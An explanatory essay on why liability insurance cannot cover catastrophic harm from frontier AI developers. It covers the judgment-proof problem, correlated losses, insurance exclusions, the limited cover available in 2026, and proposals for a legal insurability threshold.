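# The limits of liability insurance for catastrophic AI harm, and where the law should set an insurability threshold

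## Liability insurance and the company that cannot pay

Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees, in return for a premium, to pay the damages that its customer owes to other people. Drivers, hospitals and chemical companies all buy it. The contract always limits how much the insurer will pay, and the customer owes the rest. The limit hardly matters for most businesses, since few accidents come near it. It matters a good deal for the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because the worst accidents that researchers fear from those systems would cost far more than insurers will agree to pay.

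The threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent when a company can neither pay for a disaster nor buy insurance to cover it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has built on older ideas about damages and insurance to propose that courts treat the risk of such disasters differently from the risk of ordinary accidents.

### Damages, negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it, even if the two sides never had a contract. A plaintiff who wins ordinarily receives compensatory damages, which in theory are large enough to make the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured. Courts can sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter. In the United States they can do so only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, as Weil explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing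 Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

Damages also influence companies that have not yet hurt anyone. A company that releases a risky product keeps the profits, while strangers may bear the harm. If the company knows it will have to pay for that harm, it has a reason to take it into account. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey by a Harvard professor of law and economics, expresses this reasoning as a formula. Let x be the company's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that must always pay h faces that same total, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society.

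Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, careless or not. Courts keep this rule mostly for unusually dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of dynamite blasting and keeping a pet tiger. The usual rule is negligence, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. In Shavell's model, negligence, like strict liability, leads the company to take the right amount of care, because by doing so it escapes liability. Under strict liability a court needs to know only the size of the harm, while under negligence it must also work out what proper care would have been and what the company did. Negligence also gives a careful company too little reason to ask whether it should carry on the activity at all, or on such a scale, because the company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

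Scholars disagree about which liability rule suits AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. He also warns that the prospect of liability under any rule can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their systems' risks. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would add strict liability for developers of the most advanced AI to the existing grounds for a lawsuit. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld cautions that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised their own cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth to them.

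### The judgment-proof problem

This reasoning assumes that the company can pay. A company that cannot pay the damages it would owe is judgment-proof, and liability does not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the classic account. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability like one that creates a $30,000 liability, since they lose $30,000 either way. In the formula, an injurer with assets y smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, and so spends too little on care.

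Suppose an AI company with $5 billion to lose plans to release a system that carries a 1% risk of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. But the company cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $250 million, but it would reduce the company's expected loss by only $25 million, so a company that considers only its own finances would refuse it.

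Under strict liability, the company would take the precaution only if it had more than $20 billion at stake, because the precaution reduces its expected loss by half a percent of that amount. Under negligence the threshold is $10 billion, provided that a court would regard the precaution as part of proper care, because a careful company then escapes the whole 1% chance of paying. With $5 billion at stake, the company refuses the precaution under either rule. In Shavell's 1986 model, too, the problem is milder under negligence but does not go away.

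If an accident would bankrupt the company, any money it has already spent on care is money it would have lost anyway, so care comes at a discount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) takes this point from earlier work by the economist T. Randolph Beard. In principle, the discount encourages the company to spend more on care, but it hardly matters for rare disasters. In the illustration, the discount on the $100 million precaution is about half a million dollars.

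Large firms can be judgment-proof too, though Trout notes that a firm with considerable assets faces this problem only in large catastrophes. The drug maker Purdue Pharma faced at least $40 trillion of potential claims over the painkiller OxyContin when it went through bankruptcy. Under the plan that the bankruptcy court approved, some people whose addiction could be linked to a Purdue prescription stood to receive $3,500, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. Trout also cites evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay. It comes mainly from studies of environmental damage, which find a strong effect.

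Suppose the company in the illustration could buy $50 billion of cover at a fair price, meaning a premium equal to the expected loss of $500 million. Nine-tenths of that premium would go towards harm that the company would never have paid for, so it has little reason to buy. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company buys no cover at all. A legislature would therefore probably have to make the cover compulsory. The effect on care would then depend largely on whether the insurer could check that the precaution was in place and price it accordingly. If it could, taking the precaution would cut the premium to $250 million, and the $100 million precaution would be well worth buying. If it could not, the company would pay the same premium either way and would have less reason for care than before, because the insurer would now bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

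And the whole exercise supposes that somebody will sell $50 billion of cover.

### How insurers build liability cover

Trout cites estimates that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims. For a large company, the money usually comes from several insurers. IRMI's *layering*, an entry in an insurance reference work, explains that each insurer writes cover in excess of the lower limits that others have written. These layers form a tower above the retention, which is the part of a loss that the company bears itself. JD Supra's *The Jenga Effect* describes the first layer of insurance as a "primary policy", with either a deductible or a self-insured retention. The excess policies sit above it. A tower can contain dozens of policies with limits that total hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for companies that buy insurance. Several insurers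 often share one layer, each taking a stated percentage of it.

Take a small tower, again with invented figures:

| Part of the tower | Pays for losses between |
|---|---|
| Retention (the company itself) | $0 and $10 million |
| Primary policy | $10 million and $50 million |
| First excess layer | $50 million and $100 million |
| Second excess layer | $100 million and $200 million |

If the company owes $120 million, it pays $10 million, the primary insurer pays $40 million, the first excess insurer pays $50 million, and the second pays the last $20 million. If the company owes $500 million, the insurers together pay $190 million and the company must pay the other $310 million itself.

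A liability policy can have a per-event limit, which caps what the insurer pays for one accident, and an aggregate limit, which caps what it pays over the whole policy period. The per-event limit applies to a single disaster, however many people it hurts. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a $5 million limit per claim. A data breach affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits. The insurer owes at most $5 million because all the lawsuits stem from one error. Courts may have to decide which limit applies. After an explosion at an oil and gas well injured several workers, the Illinois Appellate Court (2013) held that two policies' per-event limits of $1 million and $500,000 applied, rather than their aggregate limits, which were twice as high.

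A tower can also have gaps in its cover. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from a policy, and losses from war and nuclear accidents are standard examples. Excess insurers often agree to "follow form", meaning they adopt the terms of the policy underneath, but PropertyCasualty360's *Coverage Layers* (2025) points out that most such promises hold only where the two policies do not conflict. Lawyers at Reed Smith warn that one layer may therefore exclude a loss that the primary policy covers. Some layers also begin to pay only after the policies below have paid their full limits. Suppose the first excess layer in the table excludes harm from AI and the second has this payment condition. The company that owes $120 million could then lack $70 million of the cover it expected, though only one of its policies mentions AI.

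Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, which is structured much like the tower. In one common form, defined in IRMI's *aggregate excess of loss reinsurance*, the reinsurer contributes once the insurer's total losses pass an agreed amount. An insurer that passes on part of its risk this way can offer a larger layer than its own capital would support.

### Harm that no damages can reach

Weil calls harm "practically non-compensable" when nobody could, in practice, sue for damages or collect them. In the AXRP interview he distinguishes three kinds. The most extreme is human extinction, which would leave no one to sue. A lesser disaster might disrupt society so badly that the courts no longer function. In the third kind, people survive and the courts still work, but the damages are more than any company and its insurers could pay. Weil's example is a system that kills a million people.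 The award would bankrupt the developer, no plausible policy would cover it, and most of the damages would go unpaid.

This section is mainly about the last, financial kind, which is the judgment-proof problem on a very large scale. It is the only one of the three in which more insurance would directly help the victims. Insurance cannot compensate anyone for extinction, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, still treats existential risks together with other uninsurable ones, because in each case hardly anyone could be held to account afterwards and a developer has too little reason to avoid the risk beforehand. Extinction and the collapse of the courts would make liability unenforceable whoever caused the harm, whereas whether damages are too large to pay depends on who has to pay them and what cover they could buy, and both can change.

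### The market ceiling and the insurability threshold

The market ceiling is the most liability cover a given developer can buy for a given kind of loss. It can differ between developers, or between a cyberattack and a chemical accident, and it can change from year to year. The insurability threshold, by contrast, is an amount of harm, set by a legislature or a court, above which courts would treat a risk as too large for ordinary damages. Below the threshold, compensatory damages would apply as usual. For risks above it, Weil would use punitive damages, which a developer would pay after a smaller accident that could have gone much worse.

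Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, but that his paper had assumed an insurability threshold of $1 trillion, about 100 times as much. He now thinks the law should start with a low threshold and let developers show that they can insure for more. A developer that proved it could take out a $100 billion policy would have a threshold of $100 billion.

A developer may also be able to pay more than the ceiling, because it has assets of its own. Trout argues that insurance would do little to make the largest AI companies less judgment-proof, because they control so much wealth, but that it should reliably help with smaller ones. A legislature that looked only at the insurance market could therefore underestimate how much a rich developer can pay.

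Setting the threshold too high or too low causes problems. Suppose the threshold is $1 trillion, and a developer can buy only $10 billion of cover and has a few billion more in assets. If its system causes $200 billion of harm, the law treats the risk as one for ordinary damages, but most of those damages will never be paid, and nothing made the developer pay for the risk in advance. Now suppose the threshold is $10 billion and the developer has $100 billion of cover. A risk of $50 billion of harm counts as uninsurable even though insurance would pay the victims, and the developer may pay for the same risk twice, through premiums and punitive damages.

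## Why insurers stop adding cover

Premiums roughly cover the claims of an average year. In a bad year the insurer has to draw on its capital, the money its investors have put at risk. Those investors expect a return whether or not the bad year comes, so the worse the bad year could be, the more capital the insurer needs and the more it must charge. The market ceiling is the point at which customers refuse to pay the price or the insurer runs out of capital.

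### From the premium to the capital behind it

In an example with invented figures, an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each to companies that use AI. Each company has a 1% chance per year of a loss that uses up its whole policy. On average, ten companies a year will have such a loss, so the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and must charge each company at least $100,000 a year.

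Suppose first that the losses are independent, so that one company's loss makes another's no more likely. The number of losses has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and the chance of more than 19 losses is below 1 in 200. An insurer that wants to survive all but the worst year in 200 therefore needs $190 million. Premiums supply the expected $100 million and investors supply the other $90 million. If investors want a return of 10% a year for putting their money at risk, the insurer must charge another $9 million, which brings total premiums to $109 million before expenses and investment income.

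Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and suffer losses only when a fault in that model hits all of them together. Each company still has a 1% chance of a loss each year. On average, nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year everybody does and claims total $10 billion. The expected loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer wants to survive even rarer events than this, so it now needs $9.9 billion of capital on top of the expected loss.

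| | Independent losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss in a 1-in-200 year | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital above the expected loss | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | $9 million | $990 million |
| Total premium | $109 million | $1.09 billion |
| Premium per policy | $109,000 | $1.09 million |

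Each customer would pay $1.09 million a year to insure a 1% risk of losing $10 million. Nine years of premiums would nearly equal the policy's maximum payout. Even if investors accepted a 5% return, the total premium would still be $595 million. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for cover of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but this does not show that they would pay ten times as much.

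Insurers normally welcome more customers because a bigger pool reduces the capital they need per policy. If the insurer in the illustration sold 2,000 independent policies instead of 1,000, the capital it needed per policy would fall from $90,000 to $60,000. But with the shared model, every new policy requires another $9.9 million of capital, no matter how many the insurer has already sold. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), once a single loss can dwarf the rest of an insurer's business, each additional policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

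A single $10 billion policy for an AI developer poses the same problem. If the developer has a 1% chance of a total loss, the policy has the same expected loss and the same loss in a bad year as the thousand policies that share a model, taken together, so it has the same price.

### How much of the loss other business can absorb

The illustration is too harsh in one respect, because it assumes the insurer has no other business. A real insurer also covers ships, hospitals and houses, and the year an AI model fails will probably be an ordinary year for hurricanes, so the capital behind the hurricane policies can help pay the AI claims. Several insurers can also share the risk through a tower and pass some of it to reinsurers. The insurance broker Aon estimated that reinsurers worldwide had $735 billion of capital in mid-2025. A $10 billion loss would use up less than 1.5% of that, but a $1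 trillion loss would exceed it, and the same capital also has to support every other risk reinsurers have taken on.

This spreading works only if AI losses are unrelated to the insurer's other losses. One might expect Jia et al. to be optimistic that they are.

Jia and colleagues wrote for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are insurance chief executives, and they urge insurers to enter this market. But they warn that losses from generative AI can spread very quickly between customers and hit many kinds of insurance at once. One insurer may have sold liability cover to a developer, cyber cover to a bank that uses the developer's model, and malpractice cover to a hospital that uses it too. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

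Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on risks of this kind, told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error (reported in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Even at $1 million each, 10,000 claims would total $10 billion. Kalinich has also warned that a severe AI shock could disturb financial markets while the claims were coming in, Reinsurance News reported. An insurer's investments might then lose value just when it needed to sell them.

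The $400 million figure is one broker's example, not a measured ceiling. Kalinich also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with many others, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. The paper predicts that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. The two statements are compatible if insurers have spread the larger loss widely and prepared for it, because Kalinich's worry is about claims they have not prepared for.

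### No loss history

So far the insurer has known that the risk is 1%, but for a new technology it has to guess. Suppose the 1,000 customers' losses are independent again, but the insurer thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that the true yearly risk is 0.1% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 9.1%. The average risk is still 1% and the expected loss still $100 million, but the 1-in-200 year now costs about $1.06 billion instead of $190 million, and the premium rises from $109 million to about $196 million. The insurer's ignorance has much the same effect as a shared fault, because a wrong guess affects every policy at once.

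The size of an AI loss is as hard to estimate as its probability. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, to the $1.5 billion that the developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. The paper attributes them all to AI systems that confidently produce false content. That explanation is too broad, since the copyright case concerned training data and another example is a fraud that used faked images of a firm's executives. Still, an insurer that covers "AI" without defining it could receive any of these claims.

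### Risks that change faster than the policy

Liability policies usually run for a year, and insurers set the price at the start. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months. At that rate, by the end of the policy the insurer will be covering agents that can do tasks eight times as long. Longer tasks give an error more time to do damage before anyone notices, though they do not necessarily lead to larger losses. Customers may also change models, give an agent access to new systems or use it far more before the policy comes up for renewal.

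The evidence on whether the risk is growing is mixed. Trout and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew so much faster that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The data are noisy, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, and cover very different kinds of harm. But the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe, with earlier disputes over refunds followed by lawsuits over deaths.

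Fewer but larger losses are worse for an insurer even when they cost the same on average. If each of the 1,000 independent customers had a 0.1% chance of a $100 million loss, instead of a 1% chance of a $10 million one, the expected total loss would still be $100 million, but losses in a 1-in-200 year would rise from $190 million to $400 million.

### Buyers who know more than the insurer

Suppose half of the 1,000 customers are careful, with a 0.5% risk, and half are careless, with a 1.5% risk. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $100,000. The careful companies expect to lose only $50,000 a year, so many of them will not buy. The insurer is left with the careless ones, who cost it $150,000 each, and has to raise its price again. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and it occurs in addition to moral hazard.

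There are signs that AI insurers will face adverse selection. Jia and colleagues found that companies that used generative AI more, or had suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for insurance. That alone does not prove adverse selection, because an insurer can ask about past failures and charge for them. The problem arises with risks the insurer cannot easily find out about. According to CSIS, a 2025 survey of 144 market participants by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, found that insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from similarly capable models from different companies. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. An insurer that did not run such a test would have charged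 those companies similar premiums.

Insurers can narrow the information gap by making the customer bear part of each loss, requiring independent audits, or refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's safety conditions. CSIS regards this gap as the most fundamental obstacle to AI insurance and argues that fixing it would make every other obstacle easier to fix. This seems right for adverse selection and moral hazard, but much less so for correlated losses. Confirming that the shared model carried exactly a 1% risk would not reduce the $9.9 billion of capital needed. An audit would help only if it also led the developer to make the fault less likely or less damaging.

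### Unsettled law

A liability insurer pays when its customer is liable, so it has to predict court decisions as well as accidents. Geistfeld reports that many scholars think the opacity of AI systems will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove that a developer was negligent or that its product was defective. They see this as a reason for strict liability. Geistfeld warns that strict liability would greatly expand what liability insurers have to cover, often for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers.

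Suppose victims can prove negligence in only one case out of five. A move to strict liability could then multiply an insurer's expected payments by five, even if the number of accidents stayed the same. A single judgment or statute would affect many policies at once and, depending on how it took effect, could also apply to policies the insurer had already sold at the old price.

More basic questions are also unsettled. Jia and colleagues note that until fairly recently it was unclear how far European product liability law treated software as a product, and that American courts are still working out what standard of care applies to the use of software. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that it may be hard to establish whether a cyberattack involved AI, and therefore whether a policy that excludes AI would pay.

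### Solvency rules

In the shared-model case, an insurer might be tempted to ignore the bad year and charge $109 million instead of $1.09 billion. It would keep the premiums in the 99 good years and go bankrupt in the other one. It would then be judgment-proof itself, and the customers and victims who relied on it would go unpaid. Insurance law tries to prevent this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital for the risks they take. CSIS explains that when a risk no longer justifies the capital, insurers narrow the cover, raise the price or attach conditions.

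Such rules can still miss a rare catastrophe. Suppose each customer's 1% risk consists of a 0.9% risk of its own and a 0.1% risk shared with every other customer. A rule based only on the 1-in-200 year would require about $180 million. This is slightly less than if all the losses were independent, because the shared disaster happens only once in a thousand years and so falls outside the rule's threshold. An insurer that complied with the rule would still be unable to pay the $10 billion.

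A cautious insurer limits how much it can lose from any one cause. If it will risk at most $500 million on a single AI model, it can sell 50 policies of $10 million each to companies that depend on that model. It will then refuse a 51st company, no matter how careful that company is or how much that company offers to pay.

### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers have a standard checklist for these problems, the nine criteria of insurability that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society. Jia and colleagues applied the criteria to generative AI.

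| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses happen by chance, at a rate it can identify | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | It can afford the worst loss | Failures in critical sectors could threaten insurers' solvency |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation could make incidents very costly |
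| Loss frequency | Enough losses, in a large pool of similar customers, to estimate the rate | Little data and very varied uses, though data should improve |
| Information asymmetry | The buyer knows little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover the costs and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
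| Acceptable limits | Limits are high enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Some uses produce harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Generative AI received the worst score on three criteria: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. Jia and colleagues class these as violations of insurability under traditional insurance models. By CSIS's count, five of the other criteria received the middle score and one the best. All three violations are actuarial, but Jia and colleagues also find generative AI less insurable than older kinds of AI, especially on the market and societal criteria. They describe the scoring as subjective and open to debate.

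The study also concerns businesses that use generative AI, and its examples of large losses are service disruptions, fraud and wrong medical advice. The maximum possible loss would presumably be at least as much of an obstacle to insuring a developer against far worse accidents. Lack of information might be less of an obstacle, because there are few such developers and an insurer could afford to examine each one closely.

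An insurer may still cover a risk that scores badly, because it can bring the maximum loss on any policy within its means by setting a low enough limit. Jia and colleagues expect insurers to set such limits, as they did in the early days of cyber insurance. Privcore, in a white paper on insuring generative AI, sorts harms by the number, size and correlation of the claims. It expects insurers to cover the milder categories and thinks that Berliner's criteria may rule out only the category in which claims are numerous, large and highly correlated.

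### What experience can and cannot fix

Insurers have priced unfamiliar risks before. Trout and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where insurers with very little data estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. Insurers have also helped reduce risks. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists set up a project that pooled claims records and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in that decade to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many observers attribute much of the fall to the pooled records.

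Based on such precedents, Trout and colleagues believe that companies that build or use AI agents could buy cover in the billions of dollars by 2030, if insurers cooperate on data and standards. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so he has an interest in the optimistic view. Even so, he and his colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for the largest catastrophes, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen.

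Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow terms and very low limits, and CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues report that companies with cyber insurance still recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach, which they blame on insurers' reluctance to share data and agree on minimum security standards. EconoFact expects past losses to be a weak guide to AI risk, as they have been for cyberattacks. It thinks AI probably poses greater risks because it is more complex and changes so quickly.

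Experience will probably help most with frequent, independent losses. The insurer that could not tell whether a risk was 0.1% or 9.1% would know after a year, because its 1,000 customers would suffer about one loss in the first case and about 91 in the second. Courts will also settle some of the open legal questions, and audits can show insurers more of what their customers know. The speed of change will remain a problem while the technology keeps developing at close to its present rate, although insurers can test a new system directly instead of waiting for claims.

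Rare shared disasters are much harder to learn about. If the shared model has a 1% chance of failing each year, the probability of ten years without a failure is 90%. If the chance is 0.1%, the probability is 99%. An insurer that saw no failures in ten years would therefore learn very little about which of the two risks it faced, and the model would have changed many times in the meantime.

The $1.09 billion premium already assumes that the insurer knows the risk exactly, so better information would not solve the problem. The price would fall if customers used a wider range of models, or if developers made shared faults less likely or less damaging. Insurers can also exclude losses caused by the failure of an outside company's model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. This would make companies that use AI easier to insure, because their remaining losses would be closer to independent.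 Those companies would bear the loss from a shared fault, though they could try to recover it from the developer. The developer would then need a very large policy of its own, and its insurers could spread the risk over only a handful of other developers.

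## How much cover AI developers can get, and how large the losses could be

No developer seems able to buy a policy of that size in 2026. The most AI cover the press has reported for any developer is $300 million, which OpenAI was said to have in October 2025. Companies in a few other industries can insure themselves for billions, and the richest AI developers now have more cash than any insurance programme would pay. The worst accidents could cost more than that cash and insurance combined.

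### The largest liability programmes in any industry

Weil's figure of about $10 billion comes from an April 2024 interview with AXRP. Trout, writing in 2025, looked for an upper bound. The largest property and casualty policies he found, which cover damage to property and liability to other people, belonged to airlines and nuclear power operators and had limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several such policies, which can bring their total cover into the low tens of billions, but Trout is certain that no company has more than $20 billion. The two figures are roughly consistent, since Weil meant single policies and Trout meant a company's combined policies.

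Trout also estimates, using 2023 data, that American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the industry's term for capital. Like the reinsurers' capital, this surplus also has to support every other risk the insurers have taken on. Trout uses premiums to estimate that the combined limits of all American property and casualty policies are $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or roughly $27 to $41 for each dollar of surplus. Insurers can promise this much because few policies pay their full limits in any one year.

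Small industries can buy much less than $20 billion. ProgramBusiness' *Hartwig speaks to congressional panel* reports testimony by the insurance economist Robert Hartwig that appears to date from the debate after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Offshore energy companies could then typically buy about $1 billion of liability cover, or perhaps $1.5 billion in some circumstances. Hartwig told the panel that insurers could not provide $10 billion, partly because energy insurers worldwide collected no more than $3 billion a year in premiums. A single $10 billion claim would therefore have used up more than three years of premiums.

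### The AI cover on sale

According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, the reinsurer Munich Re and several startups were selling specialist AI liability policies in 2026 with limits between $2 million and $50 million. Annual premiums ranged from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. If 1,000 customers each paid $300,000 a year, insurers would need about 33 years of premiums to pay one $10 billion claim.

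OpenAI has reportedly bought more cover than the specialist policies offer. In October 2025 Bipasha Dey of Reuters summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. Another source told the newspaper the figure was much lower, but all its sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits it already faced. Anthropic's copyright settlement, at $1.5 billion, was five times the $300 million figure. OpenAI may have bought more since, though people in the insurance trade still described a severe shortage of cover a year later.

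In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2026, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sold it. Nick Studer, head of the insurance broker Marsh Risk, said there was too little capacity for every kind of risk that the AI boom was creating, but that this was changing. Testudo sells AI insurance and Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so both benefit when companies worry about being underinsured, which is a reason to be careful with their estimates of how much cover developers need. Their claim that cover is missing is easier to trust, because an insurer with billions of dollars of AI cover to sell would want customers to know.

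In addition to specialist AI policies, developers may be able to claim on their ordinary business insurance, including general liability and cyber policies. Many of these policies do not mention AI, and insurers call the cover they provide for AI losses "silent". Aon estimated that silent cover made up more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers were carrying. Trout reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen by 2025, such as false statements by chatbots, and that courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. The most cover a developer can buy for an ordinary accident may therefore be more than $300 million. How much more depends on whether its insurers have started to exclude AI.

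### What ordinary policies exclude

Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms to third parties. Trout notes that developers practically need it before large companies will do business with them. Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Its three new optional clauses excluding harm from generative AI took effect in January 2026.

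The National Law Review explains what each clause does. Form CG 40 47 is the broadest. It excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the insurance industry's term for harms such as defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so a developer with that clause would still have cover if its system contributed to a death. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate kind of cover, for harm caused by a company's products or finished work.

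The scope of an AI exclusion depends heavily on the words that connect the AI to the harm. CG 40 47 applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, and another article in the National Law Review points out that this phrase may not require the insurer to show that the AI was the only cause. Suppose a chatbot gives a factory worker bad advice about storing chemicals, the worker's supervisor fails to check it, and the chemicals explode. The insurer could argue that the exclusion covers the whole claim, even though a careful supervisor would have prevented the accident.

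Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers file state by state, so one company that wants the same clause everywhere adds dozens to that total, which averages about 48 filings per state. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS, but an insurer with permission to use a clause does not have to put it in any policy. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law described the rollout as limited, and the broker Marsh has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions. The filings show that insurers are preparing to withdraw silent cover, but much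 of that cover probably still existed in late 2026.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion. It applies to several specialist kinds of policy, including those that protect directors or cover professional mistakes, and may reach any claim involving the actual or alleged use, deployment, development or failure of AI. A furniture maker would keep most of its cover under such a clause, because most of its accidents would have nothing to do with AI, but a company whose whole business is developing AI would have little cover left.

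Specialist policies restore some of the cover these clauses remove, but Bloomberg Law found gaps in them too. Some cover a model only if the customer has declared it to the insurer and uses it for the declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. A developer would struggle with both conditions, because it keeps releasing new models and cannot fully explain any of them. Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control any given output.

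The exclusions that matter most for a catastrophe are much older than generative AI. Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer wouldn't need a clause about AI. It could invoke the war exclusion if a hostile government stole a model and used it to attack another country's hospitals, or the infrastructure exclusion if an AI agent shut down a power grid. Where no exclusion applies, the limit for a single claim is usually far below the policy's total limit. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

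### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In passages that the National Law Review quotes, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. It adds that it may be unable to get insurance for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price or at all, and could then face large uninsured losses. Losses from war, terrorism and natural disasters could also exceed its business interruption insurance, it warns.

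Companies list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later say they weren't warned. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, as saying that a sprawling list is common. The word "may" in Anthropic's warning therefore deserves little weight, and the warning gives no figure for working out the most cover the company could buy. But a company about to sell shares does not want to make its insurance sound worse than it is, and the warning agrees with what brokers and insurers have said. It also identifies who would pay first if the insurance ran out.

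### Whether a developer could pay $20 billion itself

In 2025 Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, the most he thought insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, because each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic, which then had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, might have survived if its investors had put in more money. Trout was unsure about OpenAI for the same reason. He thought xAI was safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and perhaps $4 billion of computer chips.

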